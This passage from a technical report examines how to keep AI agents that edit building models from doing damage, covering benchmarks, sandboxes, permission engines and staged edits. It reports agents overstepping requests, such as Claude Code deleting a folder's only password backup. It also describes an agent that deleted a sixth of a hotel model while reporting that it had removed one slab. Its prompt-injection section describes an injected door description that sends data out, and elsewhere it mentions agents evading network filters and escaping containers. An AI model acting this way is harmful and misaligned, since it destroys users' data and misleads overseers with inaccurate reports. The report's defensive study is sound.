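The calculation assumes that the designer's edits resemble the benchmark's tasks, that every edit is equally risky, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that nobody catches the damage. The second and third are doubtful. If most failures come from deletions in files where elements share geometry, some designers will have several accidents and others none. The share of designers with at least one accident would then be below 84%, though the average number of accidents would be the same.

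The 3.6% rate could be too high because the preservation check has no tolerance. It counts harmless changes as failures, such as storing an unrelated wall's shape in a different but equivalent form. The rate could instead be too low, because the 1,990 tasks include 200 questions that require no edit, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also left the file untouched on 22.3% of all tasks. If its roughly 72 preservation failures all occurred in the remaining 1,346 tasks, the rate for actual edits was 5.3%. That would raise the probability of damage over 50 edits to about 94%.

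The rate also doesn't measure the size of the damage. In the worst case that Zhang and colleagues describe, the trained 9B model had to delete one foundation slab from a hotel. Products in the file shared geometry, so the deletion spread to others. The edit removed 273 products, about a sixth of the building, and modified another 406. In its final message, the agent reported that it had removed only the slab. The edit also introduced 674 schema errors, so simply comparing validation results before and after would have exposed it. However, a changed profile on one upstairs wall might produce no schema errors.

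Microsoft researchers found a similar build-up of errors in ordinary documents. IT Brew's *Can you block the breach* reports that they tested 19 models on tasks of up to 20 interactions in 52 fields, including accounting and music notation. Even leading models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrupted data about a quarter of the time on average. None of the three building benchmarks has an agent make a long series of edits to the same file, so the 84% figure remains an untested calculation.

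### What the benchmarks leave out

An agent working with a designer can ask which wall the designer means. BIM-Edit forbids requests for confirmation, and *BIBIMBAP* discourages clarifying questions, so both may overstate how careless agents would be in an office. Neither can show whether an agent would recognise that it needs to ask. DrafterBench came closer to testing this, because half of its instructions lacked necessary information. The agent was supposed to record what was missing and leave that part of the drawing unchanged. Five of the six models scored lower on these tasks than on the others, with Qwen2.5-72B scoring 65.1 compared with 84.5. Models often used a placeholder for the missing information.

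Agents can change or lose some data without affecting their scores. Besides the stored quantities mentioned earlier, IfcEditBench's preservation check skips three text fields, including the one that usually holds a room's full name. An edit that renamed every treatment room "Store" in that field would pass. In *BIBIMBAP*, an agent can delete a door and draw a new one in its place, and the update can count as correct even if the new door lacks the original's fire rating.

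The benchmark files are simpler than those of many live projects. The *BIBIMBAP* files contain only the elements each task needs. IfcEditBench uses real buildings, the largest with about 4,200 products, but its tasks mainly involve walls, slabs, columns, doors, windows and rooms. It does not test pipes, ducts or detailed structural systems. In all three benchmarks the agent works on the file alone, so errors that arise when several people share a model cannot occur.

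Nobody appears to have published results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on any of the three benchmarks. These models would probably beat most of the scores above, since the best *BIBIMBAP* score by a model without special training has already risen from 50.2% to 62.9%, partly because of the editing functions. It is less certain that they would also make fewer unrequested changes, because Kimi K3 succeeded far more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on IfcEditBench, yet both failed preservation on 3.6% of tasks.

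The three building benchmarks also lack a human baseline, so they cannot show how often a designer making the same edits by hand would change something by mistake. Autodesk Research included such a baseline in a test of design edits in Fusion, in which professional designers followed the same recorded requests that the researchers gave to GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

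## Isolation: containers, virtual machines and network limits

Isolation puts a boundary between AI-generated code and the rest of the computer it runs on. On a designer's computer, the rest includes other projects, saved passwords and a connection to the office server. The stakes are lower in a benchmark, where an agent that damages a building model ruins only a test file.

The strength of the boundary depends mostly on what the code still shares with the rest of the computer. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls files, memory and the network. Programs use these by sending the kernel requests called system calls. If isolated code shares the kernel, a flaw in it can give the code access to the rest of the computer.

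### From a separate process to a separate kernel

The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest. The start-up times are for a trivial command and come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026). Wang and Zheng timed their own tool, also called Sandlock, and found Docker, the best-known container software, about 44 times slower. The last two times and the one for namespaces are typical values that they list but did not measure.

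| Method | Shared with the main system | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Kernel, files, network, the user's rights | About 1 ms |
| Namespaces | Kernel | About 30 ms |
| Container (Docker) | Kernel | About 260 ms |
| System-call filter (Sandlock) | Kernel, except for forbidden requests | About 6 ms |
| Substitute kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel | About 200 ms |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Hardware and the software that runs the virtual machine | About 100 ms |

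A separate process has its own memory, so if it crashes, the program that started it keeps running. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, ran simulation code from 34 language models this way, with a time limit. They needed both protections because some code looped forever and some crashed a meshing program by passing it impossible shapes. They also scanned the code for forbidden file writes before running it. Such a scan catches careless code but can miss a forbidden command that the program assembles while running. Without further isolation, the process can also delete any file that its user can delete.

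Linux namespaces give a process its own view of the computer. If that view contains only one project folder, the code can't reach any other. This isolation would probably have saved the 48,000 files in the September accident, because the links' targets would not have existed in the process's view.

A container combines namespaces with limits on memory and processor use, and has its own program files. It usually adds little overhead. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each container used about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at its peak, and running code took about 2% of the agent's total time. But Wang and Zheng found that a database in Docker reached only 76% of its normal speed. The main weakness is the kernel, because a single flaw in it is enough for code to escape (*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, 2026).

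A system-call filter makes the kernel reject certain requests, such as opening a file outside the project folder. Sandlock needs no administrator rights and passed all ten of its developers' checks, including one in which a program tried to contact an address that was not on its allowed list. But Wang and Zheng say it is not meant to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine where hostile customers share a computer.

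gVisor handles most system calls itself, so fewer of them reach the real kernel. This slows down work with files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, puts the cost at 20–40% for reading files from start to finish and 2–5 ms for each new network connection. The language model took 500–3,000 ms to reply, so users would hardly notice the connection delay. The real kernel still handles some calls, which is why *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of containers that each run in a virtual machine.

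A virtual machine has its own kernel, so hostile code would have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the main system. That software is a much smaller target. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) ranks virtual machines above containers but does not settle where filters belong, because that depends on the kind of attack.

Loading packages and data can delay a sandbox more than setting up the boundary does. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a set of small snapshots with different packages already loaded. This cut start-up time by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing methods that used the same storage, and total running time by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3. A sandbox for work on building models could use a snapshot with IfcOpenShell already loaded. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that IsolateGPT,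 an earlier design that separated an AI assistant's third-party apps from one another, added less than 30% overhead to most of the queries its developers tested.

Speed is therefore a weak reason to do without a sandbox, yet most people do. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. Another 35 had never used one, and 60% of those had never considered it. People who had tried sandboxes complained mostly about network settings, having to set up their tools again, and sharing files. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among architects is probably lower.

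### Why desktop design software is hard to isolate

Containers, virtual machines and network limits isolate a program, but an agent's Revit code usually runs inside Revit's own process, with the same memory and rights, so these methods can't separate the code from Revit. Blocking the code's network access also blocks Revit's, which Revit needs to check its licence and synchronise cloud models.

Revit also normally needs a Windows desktop. Many add-ins depend on the object described in Autodesk's *UIApplication Class*, which represents the running user interface and gives access to the main window and the active document. An agent working in the designer's session can make the designer wait, because Revit handles one thing at a time.

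A firm can run all of Revit in the sandbox, or it can give the agent a file to edit without Revit. The usual way to isolate Revit is a virtual machine with Windows, Revit and a copy of the project. Blender's developers also recommend a virtual machine for their server. The agent keeps Revit's full programming interface, Revit recalculates the clinic's room areas when the wall moves, and the designer can open and inspect the result. The firm needs a second Windows installation, enough memory and graphics power for a large model, a licence that covers this use, and some network access for the licence check. If somebody opens the team's central model inside the virtual machine, the agent's edits can still reach colleagues.

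### Revit in Autodesk's cloud

Autodesk's *About the Automation API* describes a service that runs Revit without a screen on Autodesk's computers. A developer supplies an add-in and links to the input files. Ames explained in slides for an Autodesk class that the service downloads the files, runs the add-in, uploads the results and discards its own copies. A firm using the service doesn't need a Revit licence for these jobs.

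Autodesk's Revit automation service has restrictions that resemble those of a strict sandbox. According to a list published in 2018 by Tammik, of Autodesk's developer support, add-ins cannot access the network, can write only to the working folder, and run with low privileges. Autodesk's *Design Automation Rate Limit and Quotas* states that a job fails if it runs for a minute without signaling that it is still working, which stops many endless loops. The network rule has since loosened. Add-ins have been able to request further input from a server during a job since August 2019, according to Autodesk's *Revit Automation Service Release Notes*.

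The service cannot run code that uses Revit's user interface. When josepht21, a developer on Autodesk's forum, asked whether copying the missing interface library would help, Tammik replied that this was "utterly, completely, unworkaroundably impossible". Nobody can select a wall in a cloud job, so the agent has to supply the wall's identifier to carry out a request such as "move this wall".

The service has no interactive sessions either, so an agent would need to submit a new job each time it inspected the model, or write one program to handle everything it might find. This suits repetitive work on many files better than a conversation with a designer.

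At first the service also kept code away from live models. Tammik (2020) explained in *DA4R Cannot Save Directly to Cloud* that a job could save only to its working folder. Developers had to download a copy of the model and upload the result. Since September 2022, jobs have been able to open and change cloud models directly, which Autodesk (2022) presented as a simplification.

To work on a live Revit cloud model, a job needs a token, a digital key tied to a particular user. Autodesk's *Revit Cloud Models Integration* warns developers that the job can then use any model and any operation available to that user. If the user already has elements checked out for editing, the job stops by default, but the developer can override this. A job with such a token is well isolated from the designer's laptop but has direct access to the live building model. A firm can go back to protecting the live model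 by leaving out the token and sending the job a copy of the file.

Speckle, a cloud platform for sharing building data, runs users' code in containers but does not restrict external calls. It monitors the containers for misuse such as cryptocurrency mining, but a script that sent a floor plan to the wrong address would look much like one making a normal connection to another service.

### A Python process with one IFC file

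Code that edits IFC files is much easier to isolate because it doesn't need a design program. A container with Python and IfcOpenShell needs no network and can start in well under a second if the packages are prepared in advance. Heimig-Elschner and colleagues used a closed container for their prototype. A firm that worries about kernel flaws could run the same process in a small virtual machine.

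The agent loses Revit's automatic updates, such as those to room areas. A firm that designs in Revit must also transfer each accepted change from the exported file back to the Revit model, which may take longer than making the edit by hand. The method works best when the IFC file is itself the working file, as it is for Bonsai users.

An office that works in Revit will probably find a virtual machine most practical for varied edits, and Autodesk's cloud most practical for jobs such as correcting the same parameter in 200 files. Sandlock and SideKernel would not help with Revit directly, because Revit runs on Windows, while Sandlock needs Linux and SideKernel needs a Mac.

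### Instructions hidden in project files

An agent's language model can mistake text that other people wrote for an instruction from its user. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in ordinary documents, a technique called indirect prompt injection. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives web pages, PDFs and emails as examples.

A building model has many places where someone could hide instructions for an AI agent, such as comment fields, room names and notes on drawings. Suppose a firm downloads a free door from a product website, and the door's description contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the project's room list to an outside address. Designers rarely read that field, but an agent that lists the properties of every door will, even if its task is only to find missing fire ratings.

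Project files can also contain code. A Blender file can include Python scripts, and a Dynamo graph can include Python nodes. By default, Blender does not automatically run scripts from unknown files, but an agent that can run any Python can run them itself.

Wang and Zheng use the security writer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate externally. If the agent cannot communicate externally, planted text may still mislead it, but an attacker cannot easily use that text to get data out. They suggest dividing a task so that the part that reads untrusted text has no network access. In the door example, one process could read the product descriptions and pass on only the width and fire rating, though it could still pass on a false fire rating.

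Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that the agent fix its list of steps before it reads any outside text. A hidden instruction in that text then cannot add a step, such as sending an email, but it can still corrupt the data used in a planned step. If the plan is to copy fire ratings from a manufacturer's PDF, a wrong rating in the PDF goes into the building model even though the agent followed the plan the designer approved.

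### What a network block leaves open

An agent that uses an online language model needs some network access. SideKernel has a switch that blocks all outside traffic except to Anthropic's server, which Claude needs to work. Anthropic therefore still receives whatever the agent reads.

Most tools use an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a strict version. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card, and every connection goes through a program on the main system. If the agent requests an address that is not on the list, a person has up to two minutes to approve it. The system passed all 13 end-to-end checks, but its own developer ran them on an early version.

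The list controls which sites the agent can contact, but not what it sends them. Many firms would allow a file-sharing site, for example, where an attacker can also have an account. Attackers and agents can also use routes that a filter does not cover. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report in which a research agent reached an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Tracekit Box makes these lookups on the main system, so code inside the virtual machine cannot send any.

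Passwords and access tokens need separate treatment, as the PocketOS accident showed. In Tracekit Box, the agent receives only a placeholder, and the program outside the virtual machine inserts the real key when a request goes to the right address. When the system copies a project into the virtual machine, it also leaves out files whose names suggest they hold credentials, but a token in an ordinary notes file would probably get through. Even then, the allowlist might have saved PocketOS's database if it had not included the hosting company's address.

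Another approach is to put only the generated code in the sandbox and keep the program that talks to the language model outside, so the sandbox needs no network access. But the code's output still goes back to the model, and if the AI client also offers email or web browsing, a planted instruction could lead the model to send the floor plan out through those tools. A firm therefore has to check every tool the agent has, including those unrelated to Revit.

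### Flaws that vendors have patched

Isolation software has its own flaws. Rashidi checked four of them against the US National Vulnerability Database. One was in runc, the program that starts many containers. Runc left open a reference to a folder on the host system, and a specially made container could use it to reach the host's files without exploiting a kernel flaw.

Another flaw let attackers inject commands through GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio. The other two were in Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a project folder before working in it. Older versions could run code from the folder, or send out data such as Anthropic access keys, before the user had answered. Design firms are exposed to this risk because they regularly receive project folders from consultants and contractors. Vendors have fixed all four flaws, so the firms now at risk are mainly those that delay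 their updates.

More flaws will probably appear. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, researchers demonstrated working attacks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules required an attack to work through ordinary use, such as opening a repository, and excluded unsafe modes. The vendors already knew about some of the flaws. In separate tests, capable language models have also escaped from containers with planted weaknesses.

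### The file inside the sandbox

Isolation protects only what is outside the sandbox. When a user starts SideKernel, it shares the current folder with the virtual machine, and Prasakis lists as an accepted risk that the agent may "read, edit or destroy anything in the mounted directory". A firm can share a folder with fewer files, or one that holds only a copy of the project model, but the agent still needs a model there to edit.

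Even the strongest sandbox would have made no difference to the clinic's floor areas, because moving the wall was a permitted change to a permitted file and involved no forbidden system call or network traffic. The same is true of the slab deletion that removed 273 products from a hotel.

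## Permission rules, approval prompts and restricted tools

A sandbox does not restrict edits to the files inside it, so limiting which edits an agent may make requires a separate control. A person can approve each edit, or software can enforce rules the office wrote beforehand. A developer can also limit the agent to tools that cannot make certain edits. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from coding agents, and one well-known result comes from a banking contest. Only the comparison between typed tools and free code used building models.

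### Actions that nobody requested

An agent can overstep an ordinary request even when nobody is attacking it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 500 harmless tasks, across about 7,500 runs. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old backup containing the only copy of the live system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. In Revit, an agent asked to "clean up the unused views" might similarly delete a view that a colleague had prepared for printing.

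Rashidi cites this study for unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, but that is not the highest rate in the study. The figure comes from a smaller experiment that ran each of 76 tasks with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the statement, but did so in 13 of the 76 tasks (17.1%) without it. Removing the statement also raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. On the 500 tasks, the highest rate was 27.7%.

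*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, found a 19.51% rate of unrequested actions over 10,000 runs with four agents and five models. Both studies built situations designed to elicit such actions, so neither rate predicts what happens in an office. The automatic marking by Qu and colleagues was also strict. When a person re-marked 50 runs, about a quarter of the violations it had flagged turned out not to be violations.

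Telling the agent what it may change is an easy precaution, but its effect varies. When the researchers also varied the style of the request and the contents of the folder, the benefit for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A model can also ignore an instruction, as happened in some of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected. The other methods therefore enforce the limit outside the model.

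### Reading without writing

The simplest limit is to let the agent read the project but not change it, as Autodesk did with its first public Revit server. This prevents silent damage through that connection. Read-only access is hard to enforce on a code-execution tool, because the tool receives all code as text, whether it counts doors or deletes them.

Kuklev's software, KIR, has 83 operations, of which 6 only query the model and 77 write to it. KIR rejects any program that mixes the two kinds, so an office could let query programs run without approval and ask a designer to approve the rest. Destructive edits also need a setting that is off by default. However, that setting is part of the program the agent writes, so the agent could turn it on unless other software checks the setting.

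Read access can still cause harm. In an example from *SNARE*, the user asks only to move a database to a new structure, but all four tested combinations of agent and model leak the live system's passwords. An agent that needs only door data should not be able to read the whole project server.

### Approval of every call

A prompt before each call lets the designer refuse an unrequested deletion. Qu and colleagues' main results lend some support to harnesses that stop and ask. OpenHands asks before continuing, while the other three products in the table are more permissive. The three middle columns show the share of runs with at least one unrequested action.

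| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed the largest share of tasks, so its low rate does not come from doing less work. But the products may differ in other ways, and the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. The study measured what agents did, so it provides little evidence of how carefully people read approval prompts.

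People probably read approval prompts less carefully as the number grows. Rashidi describes a review of deployed systems which found that users face either approval fatigue or agents that nobody controls. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, IFC-Agent, a framework for working with building models, made an average of 130 tool calls per task. If every call needed approval, a designer who spent five seconds on each would need about 11 minutes per task.

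Requiring approval only for deletions would reduce the number of prompts, but it would not have prevented the damage to the hotel model in IfcEditBench. A prompt to delete one foundation slab would have looked correct, and the designer would have had no reason to expect the loss of 273 products. Approval prompts let a designer reject extra edits, but they don't show edits the agent has omitted. In the clinic, the designer wanted the wall to move, and a prompt for that edit would not have shown that the agent had left the two rooms uncorrected.

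### Lists of forbidden commands

Some harnesses block commands that match a list of forbidden ones, such as a command to delete a folder. Most of the lists that researchers have examined were fragile, according to Rashidi's survey.

Even a perfect permission list would do little to protect the contents of a building model, because most harmful edits use ordinary commands. For example, the same command can enter a correct or an incorrect fire rating. An office can forbid deletion, but if it forbids moving walls or setting parameters, the agent can no longer do its job.

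Models have shown a similar weakness when they judge code for themselves. RedCode, a 2024 benchmark, tested 19 language models on more than 4,000 cases of risky code. According to Rashidi's summary, agents rejected dangerous operating-system commands more readily than subtly wrong code. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a line that moves a wall and leaves its rooms behind is harder to recognise as dangerous than a command that wipes a disk, because it looks like normal Revit code.

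### Rules that software checks before a call runs

An office can instead list what the agent may do and have a separate program check each call against that list. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such system, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed record of an agent's permitted actions and limits. The harness sends each tool call to a policy engine before running it. The engine refuses the call if the passport is inactive or does not cover that kind of action, if no policy exists for that action, or if a value breaks a rule. No language model takes part in the decision, so persuasive wording cannot change it. In Uchibeke's measurements, the online version took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding network time.

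For a Revit server, an office might write rules like these (an invented example):

```text
allow  move_wall, set_parameter
deny   if distance_mm > 500
deny   if load_bearing = true
```

The distance is already in the call, but the server has to look up the wall's load-bearing property and add it before the engine can apply the last rule. If the wall is wrongly marked as non-load-bearing in the building model, the engine will allow the move. The engine also checks each call separately, so an agent could move a wall 300 mm twice and pass the 500 mm limit. Uchibeke describes the same gap for payments, where several small transfers can add up to a forbidden total, and plans to add running totals.

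The best-known result for this system comes from a public contest to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, which had a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The model never requested a transfer in 202 attempts, and the engine blocked only 5 of the 586 requests that reached it. At the hardest level, which had a strict policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

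The strict policy permitted no actions and set a spending limit of $0, so it would also have blocked a legitimate transfer. The contest shows that persuading the model is not enough when a separate program makes the decision, but not how well a policy can separate good requests from bad ones. An office that wants an agent to move walls in its project files would need to know that.

Participants also chose which level to attempt, so the two groups may have differed. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system and ran the contest. The test did not cover code execution, and Uchibeke states that the system does not protect against unintended side effects of permitted actions. Such a side effect caused the errors in the clinic's rooms. *APort Vault* (2026), a follow-up, covers 14 models from eight laboratories and varies the enforcement design, but it is still about payments.

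A policy can also take account of where a value came from. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, observes that a correctly formed call may still lack authority. Suppose an agent reads a manufacturer's PDF and then updates a door. The PDF may reasonably supply the fire rating, but it should not supply the choice of door or the approval for the change. The paper's system, CXI, lets a checked value from an untrusted document fill only one named field. It also requires separate authority for the effect of the call and for making the call at all.

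In 400 test runs on code repositories, CXI let no unauthorised field, effect or call through, and agents safely completed 231 of the tasks (58%). CXI does not assess quality, so if the manufacturer's PDF contains the wrong rating and the policy accepts ratings from that source, the wrong rating goes into the model.

### Permissions that expire with the subtask

A permission can be right for one step and too broad for the next. A designer might ask an agent to fill in missing fire ratings on Level 2 and then export a door schedule. Only the first step needs write access. If the agent keeps that access, it may change a rating it takes to be wrong while it prepares the schedule.

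*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws an agent's permissions after a subtask. The agent requests access to a particular resource for a particular kind of change and receives a temporary handle. When a trusted test shows that the subtask is complete, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's tools and rejects any later attempt to use it.

The experiment compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the same share of tasks. Afterwards, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, and the other version allowed all ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the two versions otherwise behaved alike, so the comparison isolates the effect of expiry well.

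The access token in the PocketOS accident was a permission of this kind, but PORTICO could not have withdrawn it, because the token was in a file and PORTICO controls only the tools it manages. PORTICO also needs an accurate description of what each tool can do. A code-execution tool in Revit can do almost anything, so temporary permission to use it is still permission to change the whole model.

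### Who writes the rules

Somebody has to write the policy that each of these systems enforces, and Rashidi found that every enforcement method in a survey of 39 papers assumes that the policy has no mistakes. None of the access-control papers addressed harmless requests that lead to unrequested actions. Rashidi proposes replaying the cases recorded by Qu and colleagues through a system such as PORTICO to see how many it would stop.

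In a building model, a rule that is too narrow can also cause damage. If the clinic's policy allows the agent to change only the selected wall, the agent can move the wall but cannot correct the two rooms, so their floor areas will be wrong. A suitable rule would allow changes to the wall, its door and opening, any joined walls, both rooms and the boundaries between them.

Software could assemble that list for each request by following the links in the file, unless the file lacks them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a design program could use their four checks to accept or reject an edit, but a person or another program would first have to turn the designer's sentence into a precise specification. A language model could draft the specification, though it might omit the same room it overlooks in the edit.

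### Typed tools against free code

Typed tools seem safer than free-form code because a developer can test each operation in advance. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three ways to work on the 1,990 tasks in IfcEditBench.

In the first, the model wrote Python and could call the researchers' 28 helper functions. The second used MCP4IFC, a tool server that shares several authors with BIM-Edit. The third used IFC-Agent, which Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild. The upper rows of the table show how many tasks passed each check, and the lower rows show how many tasks of each kind passed all four checks.

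| | Code with helpers | MCP4IFC | IFC-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 61.1% | 39.4% | 13.6% |
| Validity | 96.0% | 85.1% | 90.3% |
| Intent | 68.3% | 50.3% | 24.4% |
| Dependency | 80.4% | 76.0% | 56.1% |
| Preservation | 96.4% | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| Creation tasks | 61.1% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| Update tasks | 62.4% | 36.2% | 14.2% |
| Deletion tasks | 51.7% | 64.4% | 0.0% |
| Questions | 82.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |

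Code did better overall than the restricted tools. More surprisingly, it also had fewer preservation failures, on about 72 tasks, compared with 229 for MCP4IFC and 482 for IFC-Agent. A restricted tool might be expected to disturb less, even if it gets less done.

Some of those failures may not involve damage. A run that exceeded the model's limit of 65,536 tokens counted as a failure, and MCP4IFC's long tool outputs caused this on 5% or 27% of tasks, depending on how much the researchers shortened the outputs. They report the better of the two results. If these runs also counted as failing preservation, they account for part of the gap.

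A more basic problem with the comparison is that the "code" option included many of the advantages of typed tools. Its helper functions each perform a defined operation and handle details such as shared geometry. Zhang and colleagues designed them for the kind of editing that their benchmark tests. Neither MCP4IFC nor IFC-Agent had an operation for edits that affect dependent elements. MCP4IFC's developers had not tested it on edits involving geometry or dependencies, and the tests of IFC-Agent had concentrated on finding information and generating models. The three options also ran under different execution limits.

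The result counts against the claim that tools are always safer than code, but it does not show that unrestricted code is safer. MCP4IFC beat code on deletions, 64.4% to 51.7%, which suggests that a tool can help when it fits the job. A fair test would give the same model the same operations under the same limits, once as separate tools and once as functions that code can call. Zhang and colleagues did not run that comparison, nor did they test this model on IfcEditBench with code and no helpers.

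### What stricter checks catch

Supporters of typed operations can reply that MCP4IFC and IFC-Agent are weak examples. KIR is stricter because it generates code for a named target only when it can match that target to exactly one object.

Kuklev tested KIR on 42 small programs without running Revit. One was a valid program for a simple room with a door and a window, and the other 41 were variations on it, most of them containing errors. KIR refused 29 of the 42. Those refusals cover every kind of error, such as missing fields and out-of-range values. Only three programs had targets that KIR could not match to a single object, and it refused all three.

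KIR accepted the other 13 programs. It was meant to accept ten of them, but the other three contained real defects. Two gave a height in metres, as in the earlier example of the three-millimetre wall, and the third referred to a door or window type by an identifier that did not exist in the project. KIR's generated code would catch the missing type when it ran in Revit, but not the wrong heights. Kuklev wrote the programs after reading the code that enforces the rules, so KIR may handle them better than it would an agent's real mistakes.

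A refusal also does not require the agent to ask the designer. In the earlier "Level 1" example, an agent that gets back the names of the two storeys could instead pick one and resubmit the program, and KIR would accept it because both storeys exist.

Free-form code can also be strictly checked. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a compiler checks all the code the model has written before any of it runs. In one demonstration, the model had to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. Its code would have subtracted 50 but then returned text instead of a number. The compiler rejected all of it, so the balance stayed at 100. A system that found the error only while running the code would already have changed the balance. In Revit, a transaction could undo a half-finished edit to the building model, but it could not restore a file that the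 code had also deleted.

LACUNA can also restrict the code to the files and tools that the surrounding program has made available. Zhao and colleagues tested this with instructions hidden in the data that agents read. The attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 949 with o4-mini. The restrictions depend on a mode that blocks certain unsafe features of the Scala programming language.

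The compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code in a test of web research and 22.4% in retail customer-service tasks. Each rejection stopped faulty code before it ran, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. On 392 customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls, a difference of about 55 tasks, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two as "on par". They suspect that models write Scala less well because they have seen less of it in training. C# is more common than Scala, so the loss might be smaller in Revit.

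Zhao and colleagues state that code can pass the compiler and still do the wrong thing. The clinic's edit would pass because moving a wall and ignoring two rooms doesn't break any type rules.

Nobody has yet compared KIR with agents that write code directly. Kuklev has published a plan for a test in which the same AI model, with the same budget, would write C# for Revit in one arm and use KIR in the other. The ten tasks range from building a single room to editing a door after its wall has moved, and one includes a conflicting change by somebody else. The scoring covers whether untouched elements keep their identity and what state the building model is in after the connection breaks during a transaction. A refusal by KIR would count as a failure unless the agent corrected the program within its budget, so the test would also show how much work KIR's extra strictness adds.

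## Edits on copies, rollback and comparison before saving

Permission rules allow or block an edit before it happens, when nobody knows everything it will change. If the agent edits a copy instead, a designer can review the changes before deciding whether to apply them to the live file. This can keep unforeseen damage out of the live file, but only if a person or program detects it before accepting the copy.

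### A copy that changes only on commit

IfcGym, the environment that Zhang and colleagues built for training agents, runs the agent's Python code on a copy of the IFC file. Changes last only if the code calls a commit command. Below, M(k) is the saved model after k calls, and c is the code in the next call:

```
M(0)   = the original model
M(k+1) = c(M(k))   if c commits
M(k+1) = M(k)      if c does not commit
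```

Every call starts from the last committed model, and uncommitted changes are lost. If an agent deletes a door and commits in one call, then deletes the door's opening in the next call without committing, the final model has no door but still has the opening.

Each commit in IfcGym also writes a numbered snapshot, so a person can replay the edits or return to any snapshot. If the agent uses up its 20 rounds, the last commit becomes the final model, even if the job is unfinished. The agent decides when to commit, so a commit only keeps the edits on the copy, and someone still has to accept that copy.

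### Staged files and a way back

YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues designed after studying agent accidents, does something similar for a whole computer. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the real file untouched. The agent sees its own version, so it can keep working. At the end, the user reviews the changes, and only the user can commit or discard them.

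After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can go back to them. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a leak if the agent has already read a password, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

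Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 routine jobs with hidden harmful side effects. In one, a script meant to format code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did not prevent the damage in ten jobs and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight.

In the remaining three, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, which Claude took to be normal. The changes were only staged, so a user could still have rejected them, but the researchers did not test whether users would.

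They also ran 112 simple file tasks to see how often each product interrupted the user.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

The last column counts only the times when the agent could not continue without the user. It leaves out the final review of staged changes, where YoloFS puts most of the user's work.

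A building team would probably gain less from YoloFS than these results suggest. It runs on Linux, while Revit needs Windows. It also describes changes as files and lines of text, and few designers can recognise a missing wall joint in the text of an IFC file.

### Fast snapshots, and a rollback that waits for an error

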